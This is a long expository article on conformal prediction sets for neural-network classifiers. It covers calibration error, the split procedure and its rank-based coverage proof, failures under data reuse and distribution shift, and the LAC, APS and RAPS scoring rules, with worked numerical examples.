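# Conformal prediction sets for neural networks, and how training affects their size

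## What a prediction set adds to a trained classifier

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for measuring how reliable a predictive model is. For a classifier, which assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, the method returns a set of labels instead of a single label. This prediction set varies in size from input to input and contains the true label with a probability the user chooses in advance. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their collaborators developed the idea in the late 1990s. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers have since adopted it widely, largely because it works with any model and assumes little about the data. It suits neural networks well because they already output numbers that look like probabilities but are often poor estimates of them.

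### From logits to an answer

A neural classifier takes an input, say a photograph of a skin lesion, and computes one real number for each of the K classes. These numbers are the logits. They can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular, so a last step, the softmax function, converts them into positive numbers that sum to one:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zₖ is the logit of class k and pₖ is the resulting probability. The network predicts the class with the largest pₖ, and that probability is its confidence. In an invented example with seven kinds of pigmented lesion, the logits are 3.0 for melanoma, 2.6 for an ordinary mole, 0.8 for a benign keratosis, and 0, 0, −1 and −1 for the other four. Softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.52 for melanoma, 0.35 for the mole, 0.06 for the keratosis and 0.07 for the other four combined, so the network predicts melanoma with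 confidence 0.52.

Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce a loss. For classifiers this is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct label, summed over the training examples. If the lesion is a melanoma, the loss on this image is 0.65. If it is a mole, the loss is 1.05. A network that gave the correct label a probability of 0.99 would have a loss of only 0.01. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) notes that the expected loss is lowest only when the model outputs the true probability of each label given the input. In principle, then, cross-entropy training rewards accurate probabilities as well as correct answers.

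The usual measure of a trained classifier is top-1 accuracy, the share of test inputs for which the highest-ranked class is correct. It ignores confidence, so a correct answer with a confidence of 0.52 counts as much as one with a confidence of 0.99.

### What a confidence of 0.9 is worth

A classifier has calibrated confidence when its stated probabilities match its success rate: of 100 predictions made at confidence 0.8, about 80 should be right. In symbols, P(prediction correct | confidence = p) = p for every p. Nobody can check this exactly on a finite test set, because hardly any two predictions share the same confidence. Researchers therefore sort the predictions into bins by confidence, compare average confidence with accuracy inside each bin, and average the gaps. The result is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

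ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

where Bₘ is the m-th bin and n the number of test examples. Suppose 600 of 1,000 predictions fall in a bin with average confidence 0.96 and accuracy 0.86, and the other 400 in a bin with confidence 0.55 and accuracy 0.50. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.08. The weights matter because bins hold very different numbers of examples, and without them, as *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) explains, a nearly empty bin could distort the total.

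Guo and colleagues drew attention to calibration by showing how poorly calibrated accurate networks could be. They trained a 110-layer ResNet, a standard convolutional image network, on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 16.53%, and it was overconfident, meaning it was right less often than its probabilities implied. LeNet, a five-layer design from the 1990s, had an ECE of 4.85% on the same data but was much less accurate. ECE was between 4% and 10% for most of the datasets and networks they tested.

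Guo and colleagues' explanation concerns the late stage of training. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can still lower the cross-entropy by pushing its probabilities on those images towards one. In one training run, test error fell from 29% to 27% while the cross-entropy on test images rose, so the network became more accurate as its probabilities got worse. Greater depth and width, batch normalisation and weaker weight decay (a penalty on large weights) were all associated with higher ECE, though Guo and colleagues don't claim that they cause it. Memorisation may not fully explain overconfidence either. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) cites work by Bai and colleagues in which plain logistic regression is overconfident even with plentiful data and few parameters.

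In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) tested three recent image networks, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, and found all three underconfident. ConvNeXt reached 86.2% accuracy with an ECE of 0.094, compared with 81.8% and 0.038 for an older Vision Transformer. The study did not separate the effects of architecture, pretraining and regularisation, so the cause is still unclear. The pattern did not hold on four medical image collections, where the convolutional networks, old and new, were better calibrated than the others. Overconfidence is still the usual finding, according to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026). But a user cannot correct a confidence of 0.9 by a standard amount, because the size and even the direction of the error vary with the network and the data.

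One cheap repair exists. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by a single number, fitted on held-out data, before the softmax. With a divisor of 2, the melanoma probability in the example above drops from 0.52 to 0.35 while the order of the seven classes stays the same. Guo and colleagues brought their ResNet from 16.53% down to 1.26% this way, and Hekler and colleagues brought ConvNeXt from 0.094 to 0.016. (The two groups drew their bins differently, so only the direction of the change compares cleanly.)

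A low ECE doesn't guarantee that a classifier is useful. On a test set with ten equally common classes, a classifier that gives every class a probability of 0.1 is perfectly calibrated but useless. The standard ECE also evaluates only the top-ranked class, so if the melanoma answer is wrong, it doesn't measure whether 0.35 was a sensible probability for the mole.

### Answering with a set

Suppose a dermatologist wants a short list of candidate conditions that contains the right one 90% of the time. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) points out that going down the network's ranking until the probabilities add up to 0.9 does not achieve this rate. The method would work if the probabilities were correct, but they are not. For the lesion above, it gives melanoma, mole and keratosis, with a total of 0.93.

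Conformal prediction checks the network's probabilities against labelled images instead of trusting them. The user sets aside some labelled images not used in training; Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 500. The network processes each one, and the user records the probability it gave to the correct label. The method then sets a cut-off that roughly 90% of these probabilities exceed. If the cut-off is 0.20, the prediction set for the new lesion is {melanoma, mole}, the two labels with probabilities above it. A clearer photograph, with a probability of 0.97 for melanoma, would get a set containing only melanoma.

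The guarantee reads

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

where X is the input, Y its true label, C(X) the prediction set and α the error level, meaning the share of misses the user accepts. The probability on the left is the coverage. With α = 0.1 the target is 90%. A stricter α yields larger sets. The 90% describes the long run over many images and gives no separate promise for this patient or for melanomas as a class. It also rests on the held-out images and the new ones coming from the same source, in a sense that the next section makes exact.

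Besides α, the method needs only the network's outputs and a held-out set of labelled examples, called the calibration set. This calibration is separate from calibrating the network's confidence, and either can be done without the other. The method is called post-hoc because it is applied after training and leaves the weights unchanged, so the network's top answer and accuracy also stay the same. *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction* (2020) stresses that any pre-trained image classifier will work, even a black box. A hospital with different patients could keep the same network and recompute the cut-off from its own labelled images.

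*Learning Optimal Conformal Classifiers* (Stutz, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2021) notes that systems for diagnosing skin conditions already tend to report the few most likely diagnoses. A fixed top-three list, however, is as long for an easy case as for a hard one, and the user can't choose its error rate. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) trained five ResNet-34 networks on HAM10K, a dermatology dataset with seven conditions, and the conformal sets reliably reached the target coverage on test images. *Fair Conformal Predictors for Applications in Medical Imaging* (2021) applies the method to 114 skin conditions, 11 of them malignant, and studies using the sets to rule cancer in or out. A set with no malignant label supports ruling it out.

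The guarantee depends on the quality of the labels used for calibration. Dermatologists often disagree about a photograph, and a dataset that records only the top diagnosis for each image leaves out that disagreement. In a case study on skin conditions, *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (2023) found that sets calibrated against the top diagnosis missed conditions that the experts considered quite plausible. Accounting for the range of expert opinion during calibration increased the average set size from 2.66 labels to 4.57.

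### Where the method came from

The first version of conformal prediction returned a single label with a measure of its uncertainty, rather than a set. In *Learning by Transduction*, Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik (1998) used the support-vector machine, which separates two classes by a boundary that depends on a small number of training points, called support vectors. To classify a new example, they fitted the machine twice, once with each possible label for that example. The "incertitude" of the prediction was the proportion of examples that were support vectors in the fit with the rejected label. They explained that a prediction with incertitude 0.05 is as likely to fail as a £1 ticket in a fair lottery is to win £20.

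In a trial on distinguishing handwritten 2s from 7s, with 800 training examples and 100 test examples, their procedure made five errors and left one case undecided, while the ordinary support-vector machine made one error. Choosing labels to maximise confidence had reduced accuracy. They therefore kept the ordinary machine's predictions and attached their confidence measure to them, an early case of adding a measure of reliability without changing the classifier.

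According to the history in Angelopoulos and Bates, Vovk and his colleagues had by 1999 reworked the idea in terms of p-values, the form commonly used today. Glenn Shafer coined the name "conformal predictor" on 1 December 2003, while he and Vovk were writing the book *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World*.

The 1998 procedure is an ancestor of full conformal prediction. For each new input, the full method tries every possible label in turn. It adds the input with that label to the training data, refits the model, and keeps the label if the added example does not look out of place among the others. Every labelled example is used both to fit the model and to judge the candidate labels. With K classes, the method needs at least K new fits for each input. *Approximating Full Conformal Prediction at Scale via Influence Functions* (Abad, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022) describes a stronger variant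 that also refits with each example left out in turn. For CIFAR-100 with 45,000 training images, that variant would take about 4.5 million training runs to label one photograph. In the paper's test on a toy problem with 1,000 training points and 100 test points, the full method took about five days. The paper's approximation, which estimates the effect of adding or removing a point without retraining, took less than an hour.

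In 2002 Harris Papadopoulos, Kostas Proedrou, Vovk and Gammerman introduced the split version, described above for skin images. It divides the labelled data in two, fits the model once on one part, and uses the other as the calibration set. Older papers call the split method inductive, because it first forms a general rule and then applies it, and the full method transductive, because it goes straight from old examples to the new one; *Hedging predictions in machine learning* explains the distinction. Splitting leaves fewer examples for fitting the model, which can lead to larger sets (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, 2024). When a neural network takes days to train, fitting it once is usually the only practical option, and the split method is by far the more common.

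### What the guarantee leaves open

Split conformal prediction gives every network the same coverage, so good and bad networks differ in the size of their prediction sets. With ten classes and a 90% target, a network that outputs pure noise would still meet the target by returning about nine labels for each image, while a very accurate network can meet it with one label most of the time. The method also handles regression, where the prediction set is an interval of numbers, but the evidence examined here concerns classification, where size is the number of labels in the set.

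Stutz and colleagues point out that cross-entropy training ignores the conformal step that follows, so it does not tune the weights to produce small sets. This raises the question of whether training for reliability gives smaller sets at the same coverage. "Reliability" can mean calibrated confidence, robustness to small adversarial changes in the input, or small sets as an explicit training objective. Each of these approaches competes with the simpler option of training a more accurate network on more data.

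If a classifier's probabilities are the true ones, keeping every label whose probability clears a common cut-off gives the smallest sets on average for a given coverage. The true probabilities also minimize cross-entropy, so training specifically for smaller sets could not improve a network that had reached that minimum. Such training can help only to the extent that a real network falls short of this ideal, and a simple adjustment after training, such as changing the temperature, might achieve part of the same gain.

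## How the coverage guarantee works and when it fails

In the skin-lesion example, the cut-off let through about 90% of the correct labels. Finding such a cut-off takes a few lines of arithmetic. The proof that it reaches the target on new images uses a fact about ranks and no properties of neural networks.

### The split procedure

The user starts with a trained network and a calibration set of n labelled examples. The user also chooses a nonconformity score, a function s(x, y) that measures how badly the label y fits the input x according to the network. A higher score means a worse fit. The simplest choice is one minus the probability the network gives the label, so a label with probability 0.52 scores 0.48. The next section compares this score with others, but the guarantee holds for all of them. The procedure has three steps:

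1. Score each calibration example at its true label. This gives n numbers, S₁ to Sₙ.
2. Sort these scores from smallest to largest and take the k-th, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up. This score is the threshold, q̂.
3. For a new input x, score every possible label and return those at or below the threshold: C(x) = {y : s(x, y) ≤ q̂}.

An invented calibration set of 19 lesion images has these scores, in ascending order: 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.11, 0.14, 0.17, 0.21, 0.26, 0.31, 0.36, 0.42, 0.49, 0.55, 0.62, 0.71, 0.80, 0.93. With α = 0.1, k is ⌈20 × 0.9⌉ = 18, so the threshold is the 18th score, 0.80. The lesion in the earlier example scores 0.48 for melanoma, 0.65 for the mole, 0.94 for the keratosis and at least 0.97 for each of the other four labels, so its prediction set is {melanoma, mole}. This threshold is equivalent to the earlier probability cut-off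 of 0.20.

If n is very small, k can exceed n. With eight examples and α = 0.1, k is ⌈8.1⌉ = 9, but there are only eight scores. The convention is then to make the threshold infinite, so every set contains every label. These sets always cover the true label but give the user no information. Avoiding this requires at least 9 calibration examples for a 90% target, 19 for 95%, and 99 for 99%.

### The proof by ranks

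The new example also has a score at its true label, Sₙ₊₁, which the user cannot compute because the label is unknown. The prediction set contains the true label exactly when Sₙ₊₁ ≤ q̂, so coverage is the probability that Sₙ₊₁ is no larger than the k-th smallest of the n calibration scores.

The proof assumes only that the n calibration examples and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution is the same in any order. Independent draws from a single source are exchangeable, and so are examples from a random split of one pool of labelled images, even though these are not strictly independent.

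Now put all n + 1 scores in one sorted list and suppose that no two are equal. By exchangeability, the new score is equally likely to occupy any position from 1 to n + 1. If its position is k or lower, at most k − 1 calibration scores lie below it, so the k-th smallest calibration score lies above it and the set contains the true label. If its position is higher than k, at least k calibration scores lie below it, so q̂ does too, and the set misses. The probability of coverage is therefore exactly

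P(Y ∈ C(X)) = k / (n + 1) = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ / (n + 1)

Rounding up adds less than one to the numerator, so coverage lies between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). With n = 19 and α = 0.1, coverage is 18/20, or exactly 90%. With n = 500, it is 451/501, or about 90.02%.

The n + 1 in the formula accounts for the new example. Without it, the threshold would be the score that 90% of the calibration examples fall at or below. With ten examples, that is the ninth smallest score, and coverage would be 9/11, or 82%. With the formula, it is the tenth smallest, and coverage is 10/11, or 91%. With 500 examples, the two choices are still one place apart, but this hardly changes the coverage.

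Ties between scores can only raise coverage. For example, if a network gives each of ten classes a probability of 0.1 on every image, every label scores 0.9 and the threshold is 0.9, so each set contains all ten labels and coverage is 100%. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore add the probability of a tie to the upper bound on coverage. They also describe a version of the method that breaks ties at random.

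The p-value version of the method returns the same sets. A candidate label's p-value is one plus the number of calibration scores at least as large as the label's own score, all divided by n + 1. The set contains the labels whose p-value is above α. In the lesion example, melanoma has a p-value of 7/20, the mole 4/20 and the keratosis 1/20, so the set includes melanoma and the mole but not the keratosis. A small p-value means that the image, with that label attached, would look out of place among the calibration images.

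### Coverage for one particular calibration set

The coverage guarantee is an average over random draws of both the calibration set and the new example. A hospital that draws one calibration set and applies the resulting threshold to thousands of patients may therefore have long-run coverage somewhat above or below 90%.

How far it strays has an exact answer when the examples are independent draws and the scores have no ties. Since only ranks matter, one can treat the scores as random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. The coverage of a threshold is then the threshold itself, and the k-th smallest of n such numbers follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution. Its mean is k/(n + 1), and its standard deviation is about √(α(1 − α)/(n + 2)). For a 90% target this gives:

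| Calibration examples | Threshold is the | Mean coverage | Standard deviation | Chance that coverage is below 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | (infinite) | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 9th smallest | 90.0% | 0.090 | 23% |
| 19 | 18th smallest | 90.0% | 0.065 | 20% |
| 100 | 91st smallest | 90.1% | 0.030 | 5.5% |
| 500 | 451st smallest | 90.0% | 0.013 | under 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 901st smallest | 90.0% | 0.0095 | under 0.1% |

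With 19 calibration examples, about 42% of calibration sets give coverage below the 90% target, and 8% give less than 80%. With 1,000 examples, nearly all give coverage between 88% and 92%. Halving the spread in coverage takes about four times as many examples.

A user who wants more certainty about coverage with their particular calibration set can choose a higher threshold. With 1,000 calibration examples, using the 913th smallest score instead of the 901st leaves less than a 10% chance that long-run coverage is below 90%, but makes the sets somewhat larger. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that this kind of guarantee requires independent draws, whereas the average guarantee needs only exchangeability.

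Bellotti and Fang (2024), in *Investigating Data Usage for Inductive Conformal Predictors*, trained small neural networks to identify which of seven tree species was dominant on 30-metre squares of forest. They divided 13,900 examples between training and calibration in different proportions and repeated each division 200 times. Coverage stayed close to the target on average for every division, but when the calibration set had fewer than about 2,000 examples, coverage varied widely from run to run. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) similarly reports that coverage in real deployments can fall below the nominal level, and proposes full conformal prediction as a more stable alternative.

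### Why training does not enter the proof

The proof doesn't depend on the loss function, the architecture or how good the network is. The score function only has to be fixed before the user looks at the calibration examples, so that the same function scores them and the new input. Training affects which function is used, but applying any fixed function to exchangeable examples gives exchangeable scores.

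The training data need not resemble the data on which the network is used. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) starts from a "legacy" classifier trained on old data that may differ in any way from the present population. The average guarantee still holds as long as the calibration examples come from the present population.

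Dabah and Tirer (2024), in *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers*, tested six combinations of network and image dataset, with accuracies from 74.4% on ImageNet to 95.3% on CIFAR-10. Under each of three scoring rules, coverage was within 0.1 percentage points of the 90% target. These figures combine 100 random splits, so they show that average coverage is close to the target but not how much coverage varies between individual calibration sets. Even when average coverage is on target, training can change which inputs get prediction sets that omit the correct label.

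### Reusing data for calibration

The argument fails when the score function depends on the calibration examples, most obviously when those examples are training data. A network usually gives the correct label a higher probability on images it has trained on than on new ones. Training images therefore get low scores, the threshold comes out too low, and the sets leave out the correct label too often. In an extreme case, where a network gives the correct label a probability above 0.99 on nearly every training image, calibrating on those images would put the threshold below 0.01, and the lesion with a top probability of 0.52 would get an empty set.

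Bellotti and Fang measured the effect on the forest data, using 2,000 examples for training and calibration. They put some of the examples in both sets and divided the rest equally between the two. Sharing as few as 250 examples pushed coverage below the target, though at a 99% target the shortfall became visible only with more than 750 shared examples. The prediction sets also became smaller as the overlap grew, which a developer could mistake for progress. Part of that gain was real, because a larger overlap gave the network more training data, but part came from a threshold that was too strict. In a separate experiment with an overlap of 250 and much larger datasets, the shortfall was mostly too small to detect, but the overlap also did little to improve the network. These results come from one table of forest measurements and one small network. A large image network that fits its training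 data almost perfectly would probably lose more coverage.

Tuning on the calibration set is a milder form of the same mistake. A user might fit the temperature on 1,000 held-out images and then compute the conformal threshold from the same 1,000. The fitted temperature suits those images slightly better than it suits new ones, so exchangeability no longer holds. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric Scaling Law of Tuning Bias in Conformal Prediction*, compared this shortcut with tuning on separate data, using a ResNet-18 and a 90% target. The extra coverage error was:

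| What the user tunes | CIFAR-100 (2,500 calibration images) | ImageNet (5,000 calibration images) |
|---|---|---|
| One temperature | 0.14 points | 0.04 points |
| A scale and a shift for each class | 1.13 points | 6.63 points |
| A whole layer of weights, trained to give small sets | 5.5 points | 21.3 points |

The error grows with the number of tuned parameters and shrinks with the number of calibration examples. Zeng and colleagues prove an upper bound on it proportional to √((d + 1)/n) for d parameters and n calibration examples, although they acknowledge that the bound is not tight. The per-class method has 200 parameters on CIFAR-100 and 2,000 on ImageNet, which is consistent with its larger error on ImageNet despite the larger calibration set there. Constraining the parameters can also reduce the error. When Zeng and colleagues trained the layer of weights to keep each image's labels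 in their original order, the error fell to 0.04 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.02 on ImageNet.

With two classes, reusing the calibration data to fit a temperature does not harm coverage. Dividing the logits by one number keeps the examples' scores in the same order, and the threshold moves with them, so the same examples fall below it. With more classes the order can change, but the measured error from reusing the data is still small. With 2,500 calibration examples, coverage varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.6 percentage points, roughly four times that error.

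Researchers disagree about whether the temperature and the threshold should be set on separate images. Dabah and Tirer use separate images, which preserves the exact guarantee. Zeng and colleagues argue that simple tuning doesn't need a separate set, which matters when labelled data is scarce. Both positions are reasonable for a single temperature, but tuning hundreds of parameters requires a separate set. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out in an exercise that using the calibration set to choose between two trained networks also breaks the exact guarantee, because the choice favours whichever network happened to do better on those examples.

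### When the new inputs come from elsewhere

Exchangeability also fails when the new inputs differ from the calibration examples. The threshold then describes a population that the user is no longer looking at. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, trained image classifiers, calibrated them on ordinary images for 80% coverage, and tested them on images with an altered appearance and added noise. They then repeated the calibration with labelled examples of the altered images:

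| Images | Noise strength | Coverage, old threshold | Average set size | Coverage, new threshold | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.3 | 76% | 0.91 | 80% | 1.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.9 | 52% | 0.86 | 80% | 2.34 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.5 | 30% | 0.83 | 80% | 5.06 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.3 | 75% | 4.52 | 80% | 5.76 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.5 | 67% | 4.95 | 80% | 10.34 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.7 | 56% | 5.01 | 80% | 17.05 |

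The average set size can be below one because some sets are empty. With the old threshold, coverage fell sharply while the sets stayed about the same size, so a user who monitored only set size would have missed the failure. Recomputing the threshold with new labels restored coverage every time, and the larger sets reflected how much worse the network had become.

Often the user has new images but no labels for them, and can set a new threshold by treating the network's own predictions as the labels. On CIFAR-100 this gave coverage of 42%, 33% and 26%, worse than keeping the old threshold. The predicted label always has the lowest score, so the threshold comes out too low and no set holds more than one label. Siahkali and colleagues improved on this by replacing the prediction with a random label wherever the network was uncertain. Coverage rose to between 86% and 93%, above the target, but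 the sets averaged 15 to 25 labels. With this method, coverage still fell to 53% on the most heavily altered images of handwritten digits.

In simplified form, a shift in the inputs can reduce coverage by at most C × L × ρ. Here ρ is how far the shift moves the inputs, L is how quickly the gap between the correct logit and the largest other logit can change as the input moves, and C is the highest density of the scores, which measures how closely they can cluster around a threshold. A network whose outputs change slowly with the input therefore has a smaller worst-case loss of coverage. This property also matters for adversarial inputs, which a later section covers.

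An easier remedy exists when the mix of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. The user can weight each calibration score by how much more or less common that kind of input has become, which requires an estimate of how the mix has changed. Noise and changes in appearance can alter that relation, and then reweighting is generally not enough.

The coverage lost under a given shift is also hard to predict. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) examined eight classification tasks using supply-chain records from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Lee trained models on records from before February 2020, calibrated them on records from February to July, and tested them on later ones. All eight tasks had a 90% coverage target, but one lost 0.1 points of coverage and the worst lost 77.1. Standard tests for a change in the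 data flagged all eight tasks, yet their results had almost no correlation with the size of the loss. The models were gradient-boosted decision trees, and those for the three tasks that lost more than 70 points all relied heavily on a single feature. This warning sign worked much less well for the neural network that Lee also tried.

### Average coverage and coverage for each kind of case

Even with perfect exchangeability, the guarantee is marginal, meaning it holds on average over all inputs. Zhou and colleagues illustrate the weakness with a network that has memorised 90% of the population and learned nothing general. Its prediction sets can reach 90% coverage by including the correct answer for every memorised case and missing it for all the others, where a user would want a warning.

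Their experiments contain a less extreme version. They trained a network to detect tumours in tissue images from one hospital, then applied it to a mixture of 90% images from that hospital and 10% from another. With calibration images from the mixture, standard conformal prediction reached 90% coverage overall but covered too few of the images on which the network was unreliable. They then added a second, smaller model that predicts when the original network will be wrong, and built its output into the scores. This improved coverage of the unreliable images while keeping the sets about as small as before. The method uses up some of the labelled data from the new population, and how well it works depends on how well the second model predicts the network's errors.

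Ideally, P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α would hold for every input x, but no useful method can guarantee this for every data distribution. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove it with a thought experiment. They take any photograph x and any label y, however absurd, and consider a second distribution identical to the real one except that one draw in a million is this exact photograph with this label. Under that distribution the correct label for x is y, so a method with the guarantee at α = 0.1 must include y in the set for x at least 90% of the time. A user with 1,000 examples has at most a one in a thousand chance of seeing any difference between the two distributions, so the method must include y almost as often under the real one. The altered draw can be made arbitrarily rare, so the 90% minimum applies to the real distribution too. This is true of every label, so the sets would be too large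 to be useful.

The argument applies to every label, so each label must appear in the set for x at least 90% of the time. With ten classes, the average set has at least nine labels at every input, and with ImageNet's 1,000 classes, at least 900. Returning all the labels 90% of the time and an empty set otherwise achieves the required coverage with the same minimum average size. The proof assumes that no exact input has a positive probability of recurring, which is nearly true of photographs. It applies only to guarantees that hold for all distributions, so a particular network may still have nearly equal coverage across inputs on particular data.

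A weaker goal is 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population, without naming the groups in advance. Setting the overall target to 99% achieves this. The prediction sets then miss at most 1% of all cases, so even if all the misses fell in one such group, they would make up at most a tenth of it. For predictions of a number, Angelopoulos and colleagues show that there is little room to improve on this blunt solution.

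Groups that the user names in advance are much easier. The user computes a separate threshold from the calibration examples in each group, and the rank argument then holds inside each one. The groups can be hospitals, age bands or the classes themselves. Coverage within each true class is called class-conditional coverage:

P(Y ∈ C(X) | Y = y) ≥ 1 − α for every class y

A single threshold can leave some classes far from 90% coverage. Dabah and Tirer measured how far coverage strayed from 90%, in either direction, in the worst 5% of classes. For two ImageNet networks, the deviation averaged 23 and 25 points with the simple score of one minus the probability, and 16 to 18 points with two scores designed to spread coverage more evenly. Chance inflates these numbers because only about 40 test images per class were left for the measurement. With samples that small, the worst 5% of classes would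 appear about 11 points off even if every class had exactly 90% coverage. The unevenness under the simple score is clearly real, but much of the deviation under the other two could be noise.

To guarantee coverage for each class, the user groups the calibration examples by true label and computes a separate threshold for each class. The threshold q̂ᵧ for class y is the k-th smallest score among its n_y examples, where k = ⌈(n_y + 1)(1 − α)⌉. The prediction set for a new input includes every label whose score is no higher than that label's own threshold.

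Calibrating each class separately takes more data, because each threshold depends only on the examples of its own class. With a 90% target, any class with fewer than nine calibration examples has an infinite threshold, so every prediction set includes its label. If a condition accounts for 1% of a clinic's images, it takes about 900 calibration images, on average, to get nine examples of it. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so it needs at least 9,000 calibration images, and with nine per class the coverage of each class has a standard deviation of 9 percentage points. Using all 50,000 ImageNet validation images reduces this to about 4 points. Reducing it to 1 point would take about 900 images per class, or 900,000 in all.

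## How model outputs become a set: three scoring rules

The choice of nonconformity score affects how large the sets are and for which inputs they miss the true label, but it doesn't change the average coverage guarantee. Most studies of neural classifiers use one of three scores, LAC, APS or RAPS, all computed from the softmax probabilities.

### The formulas

For a single input, let p₍₁₎ be the largest of the K probabilities, p₍₂₎ the second largest, and so on. Let r be the rank of label y in this order, so r = 1 for the network's top answer.

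LAC (least ambiguous set-valued classifier) is the simple score from the previous section, one minus the label's probability:

s(x, y) = 1 − p₍ᵣ₎

*Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels* (Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman, 2016) presents a rule that includes every label whose predicted probability is above a threshold. The rule is designed to give the smallest average set for a given error rate, and it does so when the predicted probabilities are the true ones.

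APS (adaptive prediction sets) adds up the probabilities from the top of the ranking down to the label:

s(x, y) = p₍₁₎ + … + p₍ᵣ₋₁₎ + U · p₍ᵣ₎

U is a random number between 0 and 1, explained below. Setting it to 1 counts the label's own probability in full. Romano, Sesia and Candès (2020), in *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage*, wanted coverage close to the target for each input, as well as on average. They started from an imaginary classifier that has the true probabilities. For a 90% target, it adds labels from most to least probable until their total probability reaches 0.90, which gives a short list for an easy input and a long one for a hard input. APS does the same with the network's probabilities, but uses the calibration set to choose the stopping total, which might be 0.93 or 0.97.

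RAPS (regularised adaptive prediction sets) adds a penalty for low-ranked labels:

s(x, y) = p₍₁₎ + … + p₍ᵣ₋₁₎ + U · p₍ᵣ₎ + λ · max(0, r − k_reg)

RAPS adds λ to a label's score for every rank beyond k_reg, so setting λ = 0 gives APS. *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction* introduced the penalty because APS produced very large sets on ImageNet. Suppose a network gives its top 20 labels a total probability of 0.94, and the other 980 share the remaining 0.06 roughly evenly. If the APS threshold is 0.95, about 160 of those unlikely labels enter the set to add the last 0.01. The network can't reliably rank labels with such small probabilities, so their order is mostly chance. With RAPS, the penalty pushes scores past the threshold after far fewer of these labels.

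### One example through all three rules

The table gives the score of each label under each rule, with U = 1, for two invented outputs over five labels, one confident and one flat. RAPS uses a penalty of 0.05 for each rank beyond the first. The thresholds are assumed for illustration.

| | 1st label | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Threshold | Labels in set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Confident output** | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.03 | | |
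| LAC | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 2 |
| APS | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 3 |
| RAPS | 0.55 | 0.85 | 1.02 | 1.12 | 1.20 | 0.90 | 2 |
| **Flat output** | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | | |
| LAC | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 3 |
| APS | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 4 |
| RAPS | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 1.05 | 1.20 | 0.90 | 3 |

The example cannot show which rule gives smaller sets, because in practice the user would compute each threshold from the same calibration set. It does show how LAC and APS score a label differently. The second label has a probability of 0.25 in both outputs. LAC uses only that probability, so it scores the label 0.75 both times. APS also adds the probabilities of the labels ranked above it, so the score is 0.80 in the confident output, where the top label has a higher probability, and 0.55 in the flat one.

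### The random term

If the confident output's probabilities were the true ones, its top two labels would cover 80% of cases and its top three 92%. No fixed list covers exactly 90%, so Romano and colleagues' ideal classifier drops the third label at random one time in six, which lowers coverage from 92% to 90%. The random U in the APS score provides the same randomization. With true probabilities, it also spreads the scores evenly between 0 and 1 for every input, so scores from easy and hard inputs are comparable.

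When the threshold comes from a calibration set, U can be replaced with any constant without losing the guarantee, as Boman (2026) points out in *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction*. With U = 0, every top-ranked label scores exactly zero, and these ties raise the coverage of an accurate network above the target. With U = 1, an image whose top label has a probability of 0.99 would get an empty set at the threshold of 0.95, even though the network is most confident on such images. The algorithm in *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction* avoids such empty sets by also including the label that crosses the threshold, which makes coverage slightly too high when the user turns the randomness off.

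For a fixed threshold, U changes a set by at most one label, but it also enters the calibration scores and so changes the threshold. Boman got consistently smaller sets by fixing U at 0.001. Every top-ranked label then scores close to zero whatever its probability, so the scores separate the calibration images that the network classifies correctly from the rest.

### How much the rule alone changes set size

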